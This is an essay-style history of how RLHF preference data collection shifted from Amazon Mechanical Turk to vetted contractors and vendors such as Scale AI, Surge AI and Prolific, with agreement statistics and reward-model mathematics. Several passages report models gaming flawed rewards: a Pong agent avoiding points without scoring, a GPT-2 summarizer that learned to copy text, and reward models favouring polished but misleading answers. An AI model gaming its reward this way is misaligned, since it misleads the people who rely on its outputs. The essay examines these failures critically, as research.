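# The move from Amazon Mechanical Turk to specialist vendors for RLHF preference data

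## Crowd marketplaces and the first preference data for language models, to 2019

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare several answers to the same request and pick the best, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as writing a good summary or a helpful reply.

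Before RLHF, researchers who wanted cheap human judgements of text often used an open crowd marketplace, a website where anyone who qualifies can take small paid tasks. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on September 30, 2026. AI laboratories have since turned to contractors they vet themselves and to specialist vendors, companies that recruit, test and manage labelers and sell the finished data. The preference comparisons that disappointed OpenAI in 2019 came from a vendor, so the early record doesn't fit well with the idea that good vendors replaced bad crowds.

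### How comparisons train a model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked out the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. Applied to text, it has three steps:

1. Labelers see one input with two or more outputs and choose the best output.
2. Developers fit a reward model to those choices. It gives every output a score, r, that predicts which one people would choose.
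3. The language model trains by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to produce outputs with high scores.

The second step needs a rule that turns choices into scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, derives the usual one from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

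P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training then minimizes, over all the comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores output A two points above output B, it predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 if the labeler chooses A and 2.13 if the labeler chooses B, in which case training pushes the two scores towards each other.

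The formula takes no account of why a labeler chose an answer. If 70% of labelers prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Random clicks pull the odds towards even and shrink this gap, but they leave A ahead of B. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. But a habit that most labelers share, such as favouring the longer answer, becomes part of the scores, and the third step then trains the language model to cater to it.

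The labelers in those first experiments were contractors who had one or two sentences of instructions and took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of video clips. Labeling 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. In the game experiments, when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model covered only part of what they wanted, and a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score. They concluded that labeling has to continue while the model trains, an arrangement called online collection that mattered a good deal later.

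### Mechanical Turk as a workplace

Mechanical Turk began as an internal tool at Amazon, whose engineers had failed to write software to remove duplicate product pages from its store. A manager, Venky Harinarayan, devised a system that split such work into small pieces and sent them to people over the internet. Amazon opened the system to outside customers in 2005, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*.

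Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both of Amazon, described Mechanical Turk's design in ACM Queue. A customer, or "requester", posted tasks such as "Is there a dog in this picture?" and set a price of at least one cent per answer. A good task was self-contained. Requesters could give the same task to several workers and accept the answer most of them chose, for example three out of five. If there was no majority, Barr and Cabrera wrote, the task was often ambiguous.

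The AWS guide *Selecting eligible workers* explains that any active worker could take any task unless the requester added conditions. A requester could demand a particular country, a minimum number of approved tasks or a minimum approval rate. The approval rate was a loose filter, because a worker with fewer than 100 submissions to a requester counted as having a 100% rate. For an extra fee, requesters could restrict a task to "Masters", workers whom Amazon's statistical models had chosen for a long and varied record of approved work. Workers could not apply for that status, and Amazon could revoke it.

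The requester alone decided whether to pay. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* gave requesters 30 days to approve or reject work and told workers that Amazon took no part in the decision. A worker who objected could write to the requester through a web form, though Amazon warned that some requesters did not check their messages every day. Requesters saw workers identified by number. IEEE Spectrum cites a December 2017 paper that put median earnings at about $2 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25. Better-paid tasks often required a long work record, and *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers spent the equivalent of 2.25 months of full-time work on poorly paid tasks to build one.

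Under these terms, workers earned more per hour by working faster, and the main restraint on rushing was the threat of having their work rejected. That threat works when the requester can recognize a wrong answer, which is much harder when workers are choosing the better of two decent summaries than when they are identifying a dog in a picture.

### The case for crowds

The classic defence of crowd labeling is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). Snow, O'Connor and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already labeled, and collected 21,690 labels, ten per item, for $25.82.

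The results were strong. Workers' average ratings of how similar two words are had a correlation of 0.952 with the published scores, compared with 0.958 in an earlier study. When ten workers voted on whether one sentence follows from another, their combined answer matched the experts' 89.7% of the time, while experts agreed among themselves on 91% to 96% of items. When workers voted on which sense of "president" a passage used, their answer differed from the official one on only one of 177 items, and the official answer to that item was wrong. Individual experts were better than individual workers at rating the emotions in news headlines, which is a matter of opinion, but on average four workers' combined ratings agreed with the other experts as well as one expert's did. The exception was fear, for which even ten workers fell short.

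Most of this strength comes from voting, and the arithmetic is simple. Let each of three labelers be right with probability p. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.7 this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so a majority vote of three people who are each right 70% of the time is right 78.4% of the time. With five people, the figure is 83.7%. At a fraction of a cent per label, a requester can buy a lot of votes. Snow and colleagues improved accuracy further by weighting each worker's vote by their past accuracy on items with known answers, which added about four percentage points on one task and three on another.

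The formula assumes that a right answer exists and that labelers' errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake makes the next person's no more likely. Snow and colleagues build the second assumption into their own model. If three labelers who are each right 70% of the time all follow the same rule of thumb, they err together, and their majority vote is still right only 70% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy. For example, if each labeler is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. The headline task shows that the first assumption can be relaxed when the requester wants to know what people in general feel, since an average of opinions is then a sensible target. It is harder to relax when the requester has a particular standard in mind.

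### Crowd ratings train a summarizer

By 2019, researchers were using crowd judgements to train text generators. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, fitted a reward model to ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles and used it to train two summarization systems. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had collected the ratings on Mechanical Turk for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, at about $0.15 a summary.

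Chaganty and colleagues first had each worker complete a ten-question tutorial, which paid a $0.75 bonus. They then tried hidden test items with known answers, the standard defence against careless workers, but dropped them because ratings of the test items were also subjective. It worked better to reject workers who finished too fast or rarely agreed with others, and to require anyone who marked a summary down to correct its faults. The correction requirement cut spam and made the ratings more consistent. Even so, different workers' ratings of the same summary's overall quality varied as much as quality did between summaries, with a variance of 0.28 in both cases.

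Averaging these ratings still produced a usable signal. Böhm and colleagues report five raters per summary, while Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three. Böhm and colleagues turned the averages into pairs and trained a reward model on them with a pairwise loss like the one above. Their best reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.505 with human ratings. None of the automatic measures they tested exceeded 0.33, including ROUGE, the standard measure, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. In a small test on 20 articles, three readers rated the system trained on the learned reward higher for 75% of articles, and the same system trained on ROUGE higher for 15%.

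So ordinary crowd ratings could improve a text generator. But Chaganty and colleagues had asked the crowd only about fluency, repetition and overall quality of language, and had left the choice of content for later work. Some of the summaries that Böhm and colleagues produced misstated the news. In one, the boxer Mayweather promised to be on time for a fight. In the article, Pacquiao promised to be punctual, after Mayweather turned up late to a workout.

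### OpenAI's "smart copiers"

In September 2019 OpenAI applied the method to a large general-purpose language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other in vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles and to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

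The labels came from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four candidate outputs, and Scale returned a labeler's pick. Offering four options let labelers compare more candidates for each text they read. The loss extends naturally to four options as −log(e^r(best) / Σe^r), where the sum covers all four. In the third step, the researchers subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the trained model drifted from the original GPT-2, to keep its text natural and within the range where the reward model was reliable.

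Scale handled quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, using OpenAI's written instructions and examples the researchers had labeled (about 100, by the paper's general account). Items on which several trusted labelers agreed became benchmark questions. Scale mixed these into the work of a larger group of freelancers, kept a running estimate of each one's reliability, and dropped those who did badly. The researchers applied what they had learned from the games and collected labels online, during training, for their main summarization runs, so they needed answers quickly. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's own summary of the work, gives the typical wait as about 30 minutes.

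The method did well on the style tasks with only 5,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. The summaries, with 60,000 comparisons, looked even better. Labelers preferred them to human-written summaries 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on the news articles.

These numbers worried Ziegler and colleagues, who looked at the model's summaries and found that it had learned to copy. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on TL;DR and 98% on news. It was a "smart copier" in that it skipped greetings and other preamble, but it hardly summarized in its own words. On both datasets, labelers preferred the output of a crude program that copied the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summaries. On TL;DR, they also preferred it to the human-written summaries, by 97% to 3%.

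The labelers may have preferred copied text because they were following instructions. They had been told to mark down summaries that contained information absent from the text, but had no instructions about copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers themselves checked 30 TL;DR summaries from each model, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, against 8 from a model trained in the ordinary way on human-written examples. But the instructions can't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to the human-written summaries, which the researchers judged to be accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI attributed that preference to labelers wanting to work quickly, which the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" would let them do.

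How far apart were the two sides? After the fact, two of the researchers labeled 100 items that five labelers had also answered, for each of two tasks. With four options, random picks coincide 25% of the time, so raw agreement flatters everyone. The usual correction is

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Applied to the rates that Ziegler and colleagues tabulate, it gives:

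| Who is compared | TL;DR, same pick | TL;DR, corrected | Sentiment, same pick | Sentiment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 61% | 0.48 | 62% | 0.49 |
| An author and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 38% | 0.17 |

(The paper's running text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR as the rates between authors and labelers; in its table those figures belong to pairs of labelers, and the table is the fuller record.)

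Even the authors, who knew what they wanted and had no reason to rush, had an agreement score of only 0.48 with each other on TL;DR. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the task. The score between an author and a labeler was 0.17, about a third as high. On TL;DR, the labelers also agreed with one another more often than with the authors, as they would if they shared a shortcut. On sentiment, they agreed more often with the authors. I wouldn't rely on that contrast, because the margins of error are two points for pairs of labelers and five for the other pairs, and every item in the check came from the original GPT-2, before it had learned to copy.

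None of the standard safeguards caught the copying. Three labelers judged each pair of summaries in the final evaluation, but the majority still chose copied text over human writing, since voting can't remove an error that the voters share. The benchmark questions had a similar weakness. Their answers came mostly from Scale's trusted labelers, so a freelancer who shared those labelers' taste for copying would have passed. The text in these questions also came from the original GPT-2, so they became easier to tell apart from the real work as the trained model changed.

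Ziegler and colleagues thought online collection made quality control harder, because Scale had to change its usual quality systems to return answers quickly enough. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. Labelers also had no quick way to report a problem. In one run, a programming error reversed the goal while the researchers slept, and labelers kept answering as the model learned to write the sexually explicit text they had been told to rate lowest. The paper suggests a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which would let any labeler stop the process.

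Collecting more labels of the same kind did not clearly improve the results. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though the researchers attributed this partly to noise. They named data quality as the limiting factor and proposed two changes. The first was to collect a large batch of comparisons, take time to check it, and train on it before collecting the next. Stiennon and others adopted this approach in 2020. The second was to give labelers a less ambiguous task, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or correcting it. Chaganty and colleagues had used a similar task to get more consistent ratings on Mechanical Turk.

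Neither proposal concerned the marketplace that supplied the labelers. Although the labels now came from a company, Scale's freelancers, like workers on Mechanical Turk, still did small, self-contained tasks for a client who knew them only by their answers.

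## Small groups of labelers who worked closely with researchers, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's next summarization project kept the same method but managed labelers differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) replaced online data collection with the batch collection that Ziegler and colleagues had proposed. The researchers also trained the labelers directly and stayed in touch with them.

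OpenAI says it used about 80 contractors. They came from Upwork, a freelance platform where clients hire named individuals, and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Scale had also supplied the disappointing labels of 2019. This time OpenAI trained the labelers and checked their work itself, on a website it had built for the purpose, and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. It said it avoided crowdsourcing sites because hiring contractors allowed a "hands-on relationship".

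### How OpenAI trained its summary labelers

The procedure became stricter as the project went on, but it generally ran as follows:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group.
2. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the people who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.
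3. In the main work, labelers read each summary before they saw the original post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which OpenAI called a "naive interpretation". Then they read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.
4. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool. OpenAI used these to compare labelers and to show them where they disagreed.
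5. From time to time the researchers labeled the same items, to measure each person's agreement with them.

Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, where they also argued over hard cases among themselves. The researchers held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements in one-to-one video calls. They kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

Several of these steps relate to the copying problem of 2019. Hourly pay gave labelers less reason to rush, although the speed threshold still put some pressure on them. A naive interpretation requires a labeler to read the summary as someone who hasn't seen the post would, which exposes ambiguities that someone who already knows the story would miss. The written instructions asked for a short summary that captured the essence of the post, so "select whatever is copied" was no longer a safe rule.

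The released dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Producing the training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

### What the agreement rates show

On pairs of summaries from one of OpenAI's smaller models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The margins are one standard error, so the four-point gap is well within sampling error, and labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Across the whole training set, OpenAI estimated labeler-researcher agreement at 73% (±3).

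Corrected for chance, the 73% agreement between researchers becomes 0.46, and the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers becomes 0.54. In 2019, the corresponding scores on Reddit posts were 0.48 between two researchers and 0.17 between a labeler and a researcher. The comparison is rough, because labelers in 2019 chose among four options and Stiennon and colleagues left out cases where either person was indifferent. Still, researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, and labelers agreed with researchers much more than in 2019.

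The labelers' judgments had moved closer to the researchers' partly because OpenAI taught the labelers its answers and kept the people who learned them. High agreement after such selection is evidence that labelers applied the researchers' standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard was a good one.

Labelers preferred summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for length. The copying model of 2019 had scored 96% on the same kind of test, which is a good reason to distrust such scores without knowing how the labelers chose.

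It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new relationship with labelers, because OpenAI ran no experiment that varied the hiring alone. The models were also larger than in 2019, the researchers had filtered the Reddit data more carefully, and both the instructions and the timing of collection had changed. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asked whether anyone had tested the claim that batch collection was better. Another objected that a "high-touch relationship with labelers" could not count as a contribution, but later raised the paper's score from 2 to 6.

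One comparison avoids the problem of model size because it involves no trained model. In 2019, labelers overwhelmingly preferred the output of a program that copied the first three sentences of a Reddit post to human-written summaries. Close counterparts of that program did poorly on Reddit posts in the 2020 evaluations. The labelers, instructions and selection of posts all differed, so this can't isolate the effect of closer contact, but the 2020 labelers were clearly not rewarding copied text for its own sake.

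For news articles, the labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, rating them 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. This time the researchers checked 143 of the judgements and examined the 20 most lopsided. In 13 of those, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers were generally right. Some of the choices that looked hasty in 2019 may therefore have been fair judgements of poor reference summaries, at least for news.

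#### Weak labelers and votes of three

Two smaller findings complicate the case for strict selection. Removing the labels of people who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and removing low-confidence labels made it worse. OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest labelers, so the test compared adequate labelers with better ones. The adequate labelers' errors were probably random enough for the reward model to average out, and discarding their labels left it with less data. However, OpenAI scored reward models by how well they predicted labelers' choices, so a bias that all the labelers shared would have counted as accuracy.

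When three labelers judged the same pair, their majority choice agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. The majority would have agreed 81% of the time if labelers' disagreements with the researchers were independent, so labelers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs.

They might have shared a bias. Or the researchers might simply have made mistakes, since a researcher who picks the worse summary by accident will find several labelers "wrong" at once. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) draws the same line between systematic disagreement and random variation. A short calculation shows that random error would be enough. Suppose every pair has a better summary, researchers pick it with probability q, labelers pick it with probability p, and all their errors are independent. Two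 people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

- researchers with each other: q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q ≈ 0.84
- a labeler with a researcher: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.82

A majority vote of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a fallible researcher only 78% of the time, close to the 77% that OpenAI observed. The same assumptions predict that two labelers would agree 71% of the time, and the measured rate was 72%.

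The voting figures would be the same if the researchers never erred and the labelers shared a bias towards the wrong summary on 16% of pairs. But the researchers disagreed with each other 27% of the time, so some of the gap is probably their own noise. OpenAI measured that disagreement on a different subset of pairs, so a mixture of labeler bias and researcher noise is possible. A bias that labelers and researchers had in common would not show up in any of these figures.

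### Screening for InstructGPT

Labeling for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, covered a wider range of tasks than summarization. OpenAI needed judgements on whatever its customers typed, including requests on sensitive subjects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. They ranked between four and nine answers to each request, so a labeler could produce up to 36 comparisons after reading a request once.

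Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and ranked answers to customers' requests. The researchers measured how closely the flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, and the researchers scored the replies out of 7. Finally, they said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. OpenAI included this last question because it wanted a team with broad coverage and could not legally hire by demographic group.

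The soft cutoffs for hiring were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The final choice was subjective. Those hired were trained and, as in 2020, had detailed instructions and a chat room. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and all found the instructions clear.

OpenAI's screened labelers agreed with each other less often than a separate group it hired from the same sources without screening. The screened team agreed 72.6% of the time (±1.5), compared with 77.3% (±1.3) for the unscreened group, whose labels OpenAI kept out of the training data. The margins are 95% intervals, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

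Screening may not have made the labelers worse. The test selected for agreement with researchers, which doesn't necessarily make labelers agree with each other. Agreement also depends heavily on the difficulty of the comparisons. In the summarization project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. If the held-out group saw more comparisons with a clear winner, they would have agreed more regardless of skill. Labelers with little preparation might also fall back on the same simple rule, as those in 2019 seem to have done. In any of these cases, high agreement among labelers is poor evidence that a vendor or screening test has found better labelers.

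*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) later compared highly educated, repeatedly trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers, with "same quality" as a third option. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other chose "same quality". So training changed whether people saw a difference far more often than it reversed their preferences, at least on general questions put to a 13-billion-parameter model.

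The held-out labelers also let OpenAI check whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the labelers who trained it. They preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. OpenAI also divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that the reward models had learned little that was peculiar to individuals. But everyone in both tests was hired through the same two routes, so the results can't be generalized to the public, or even to OpenAI's customers.

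### Anthropic's selected Mechanical Turk workers

Anthropic, which later used the vendor Surge AI, started with Mechanical Turk. The first labelers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) were US-based workers with Amazon's "Masters" status. Spot-checks had suggested that work from the general and international pool was considerably worse, though Anthropic did not compare the groups systematically.

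Anthropic's labelers talked with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. About 20 people soon accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic read their conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, because it expected people who write well to judge well too. It vetted freelancers on Upwork in a similar way.

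Anthropic ended up with around 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. They talked with Anthropic daily on Slack, where they discussed hard cases and reported faults. The Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. They took on more tasks, and being paid by the task encouraged shorter conversations. Upwork's hourly pay made it easier to get very high-quality conversations. A larger pool of Turk Masters worked less regularly, mostly on adversarial tasks.

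Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because they wanted to test a training method without prescribing values. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on the money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They gave the workers some guidance, including a warning that "lying isn't helpful".

Conventional quality checks had also failed in trials. Anthropic asked workers to review each other's conversations, but people who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two good replies to a hard question. Selecting workers by agreement would have penalized some of the most useful ones. Any benchmark soon went out of date because the models in the interface changed often.

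When Anthropic checked about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correction for chance. Anthropic suspected that the sample was unusually hard. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three experienced members of an outside lab relabeled 160 comparisons from Anthropic's released data. By majority vote, they thought the rejected reply was better in 25% of cases. In another 25%, they thought both replies were bad, a problem that better labelers could not have fixed. They agreed with one another moderately, at 0.46 after correction for chance.

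| | OpenAI summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic assistant, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | About 80 | About 40 | About 30 "select" workers, plus a larger pool |
| Source | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Upwork, Scale AI | Mechanical Turk Masters, Upwork |
| Pay | By the hour | 17 of 19 surveyed called it fair | By the task on Mechanical Turk, by the hour on Upwork |
| Screening | Speed and agreement with researchers in paid training | Four-part test with soft cutoffs | Spot-checks of writing |
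| Contact | Chat room, office hours, video calls | Training, chat room | Daily Slack messages |
| Agreement | With researchers: 77% on a subset, 73% overall | With each other: 72.6% | With researchers: about 63% |

Despite the low agreement, the labels were useful for training. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than did the workers whose labels trained it, as expected if many of the workers' errors were random and cancelled out. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Anthropic thought many of the writers' questions were easy.

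The errors that remained were ones the workers shared. They often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. The reward model made similar mistakes on a separate test, where its most confident errors were choosing polished but misleading answers over honest admissions of ignorance. Daily contact with researchers and selection for good writing had not stopped workers from taking the same shortcut.

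### Whose preferences the models learned

All three projects can be criticized for letting a few dozen contractors set the standard for systems that many other people would use. The effective number could be even smaller. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) reports that the top ten workers supplied 23,299 training comparisons in one part of OpenAI's summary data, and the top forty supplied 38,065.

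Ouyang and colleagues largely accept the objection. They say InstructGPT learned the preferences of particular labelers doing a paid job under instructions from OpenAI's researchers. The requests came from customers, most of whom had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. They don't claim that any of these groups are the right people to ask. They kept the team small because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people working full-time. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons, which hid many of the disagreements. They think no single system could satisfy everyone, and suggest that when people disagree, it may be right to give more weight to a group that an answer particularly affects, or to train models that can adopt the preferences of different groups.

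The researchers' instructions may affect a model as much as the labelers' own preferences do. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question, and its developers suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does not settle whether professional labelers follow such instructions or their own values. It adds that outsiders can't check how well a commercial model matches the instructions its labelers received, because companies keep that work private.

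How serious the objection is depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers can extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence the designers lack, or have some authority to decide how a model should behave. Labelers in the summarization project had the first role. OpenAI defined a good summary by its researchers' judgement and hired labelers because the researchers could not do all the comparisons. Agreement with researchers was therefore the right thing to measure, and a representative sample would have added little.

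That reasoning fails for questions about offence, politics or harm. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that researchers' labels would probably not be a suitable "gold standard" for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour, and that companies should hire labelers from the groups affected. But its screening for InstructGPT favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate looks less like a failure on such questions, because workers asked for their own view of what is harmful need not share the company's. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise might eventually build such datasets and involve a wider range of people in its decisions.

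A filter meant only to remove careless work can also change the values the data reflects. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two preference datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many such answers are not settled preferences. If so, hiring a more representative group would not be enough.

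Anthropic's open crowd and OpenAI's smaller team of labelers were both unrepresentative, but in different ways. Of the 115 workers in Anthropic's general Mechanical Turk pool who answered a survey, 82% were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

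## The rise of Surge AI, Scale and Prolific, 2020 to 2025

Researchers spent a lot of time recruiting, testing and checking labelers, and had to redo much of this work whenever the task changed. In the summer of 2022, two recent graduates asked roughly 15 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, about their need for human data. One researcher's team had recently spent a month writing test items, screening raters and adjusting instructions, and thought an outside organization could have cut that work considerably.

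Several companies were already offering to do so, and they differed in how much of the work they took over.

### Three kinds of supplier

Edwin Chen, who had worked on machine learning at Google, Facebook and Twitter, founded Surge AI in 2020. Chen (2020) announced the company in *Surge*, describing it as "MTurk 2.0" with an elite workforce, but most of his complaints were about the alternatives to Mechanical Turk. He wrote that in-house teams had taken months and often did poor work, and that outside labeling companies were worse. He recalled waiting three months for 10,000 labeled rows of text and finding that half the labels were spam. Although this was a sales pitch, it shows that Surge was competing with older vendors as much as with open crowdsourcing platforms.

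Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reports that Surge recruits through a subsidiary called Data Annotation. Applicants take tests that resemble the real work, and Surge then monitors them with hidden quizzes, manual review and algorithms. Surge sold a workforce that had already passed the tests, and staff to keep the tests going, though none of these checks was new.

Surge also marketed its workers' familiarity with the material they labeled. In 2022 it rechecked GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts labeled by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels badly wrong, though it had an interest in finding errors. Google had used workers in India, and sarcastic posts such as "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" were labeled "love". A majority vote would not have corrected that label if most of the workers had missed the sarcasm.

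Scale AI, founded in 2016, began with images and later moved into language. It built the labeling platforms Remotasks, for computer vision, and Outlier, for language models. It ran quality control for OpenAI in 2019 but only supplied contractors for InstructGPT.

Prolific supplies vetted participants instead of finished data. Researchers recruit from its pool by traits such as country, age or political affiliation. This saves a laboratory time on recruitment, but the laboratory still has to do most of the other work, including writing the task and deciding which answers to trust.

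### WebGPT's contractors

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) contains the clearest record of a laboratory moving to Surge. It describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI started with freelancers from Upwork and turned to Surge when it needed more data. Ten Upwork contractors provided about 25% of the data and 46 Surge contractors provided about 75%. Five people produced roughly half of the data.

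The work had little in common with a typical Mechanical Turk task. To compare two answers, a labeler went through these steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it made no sense.
2. Read one answer and rate how trustworthy its sources were.
3. Mark how well the sources supported each claim in the answer, and how relevant the claim was.
4. Do the same for the other answer.
5. Compare the two on points such as unsupported claims and coherence, then give an overall verdict.

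A comparison took about ten minutes on average, up from a few seconds in the 2017 experiments. OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons. It also collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which contractors spent about 15 minutes researching and answering a question themselves. Together these took roughly 5,100 hours.

For most of the project, OpenAI required labelers to complete every step only 10% of the time. It trained the reward model on their overall verdict alone, which the steps were meant to make less ambiguous. Labelers judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, because the researchers thought judging whether it was true would be difficult and subjective.

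Surge recruited most of the labelers, but OpenAI managed quality itself. OpenAI wrote the instructions, paid by the hour, gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Its researchers and every labeler also completed the same set of about 100 comparisons. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting a neutral answer against a definite one as half an agreement. Corrected for 50% chance agreement, the scores are 0.48 and 0.46. Agreement with researchers was about as high as on the summarization project, which predated OpenAI's use of Surge, even though WebGPT's comparisons were probably harder. The figures combine Surge's labelers with freelancers from Upwork, so they can't be used to compare the quality of the two groups.

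People at OpenAI told the two graduates that they had used Surge mainly to find contractors. They were generally satisfied but found it hard to get very capable people for regular hours. One estimated that data collection took about 60% of the WebGPT team's effort, even with a vendor. Improving quality further took the researchers' own time, and they couldn't simply pay a vendor to do it. Chen replied that Surge also wrote instructions, built interfaces and ran quality checks for customers, and that the company should explain this better.

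The graduates had considered founding an organization to supply such data but decided against it. No laboratory described human data as a bottleneck that it urgently wanted to pay someone to remove, and most of those that had tried Surge wanted to stay with it. The graduates expected a company serving alignment researchers to have about ten staff after five years, even if things went unusually well. This forecast may have been right for that niche, but it is little guide to demand from laboratories building commercial assistants, which soon became enormous.

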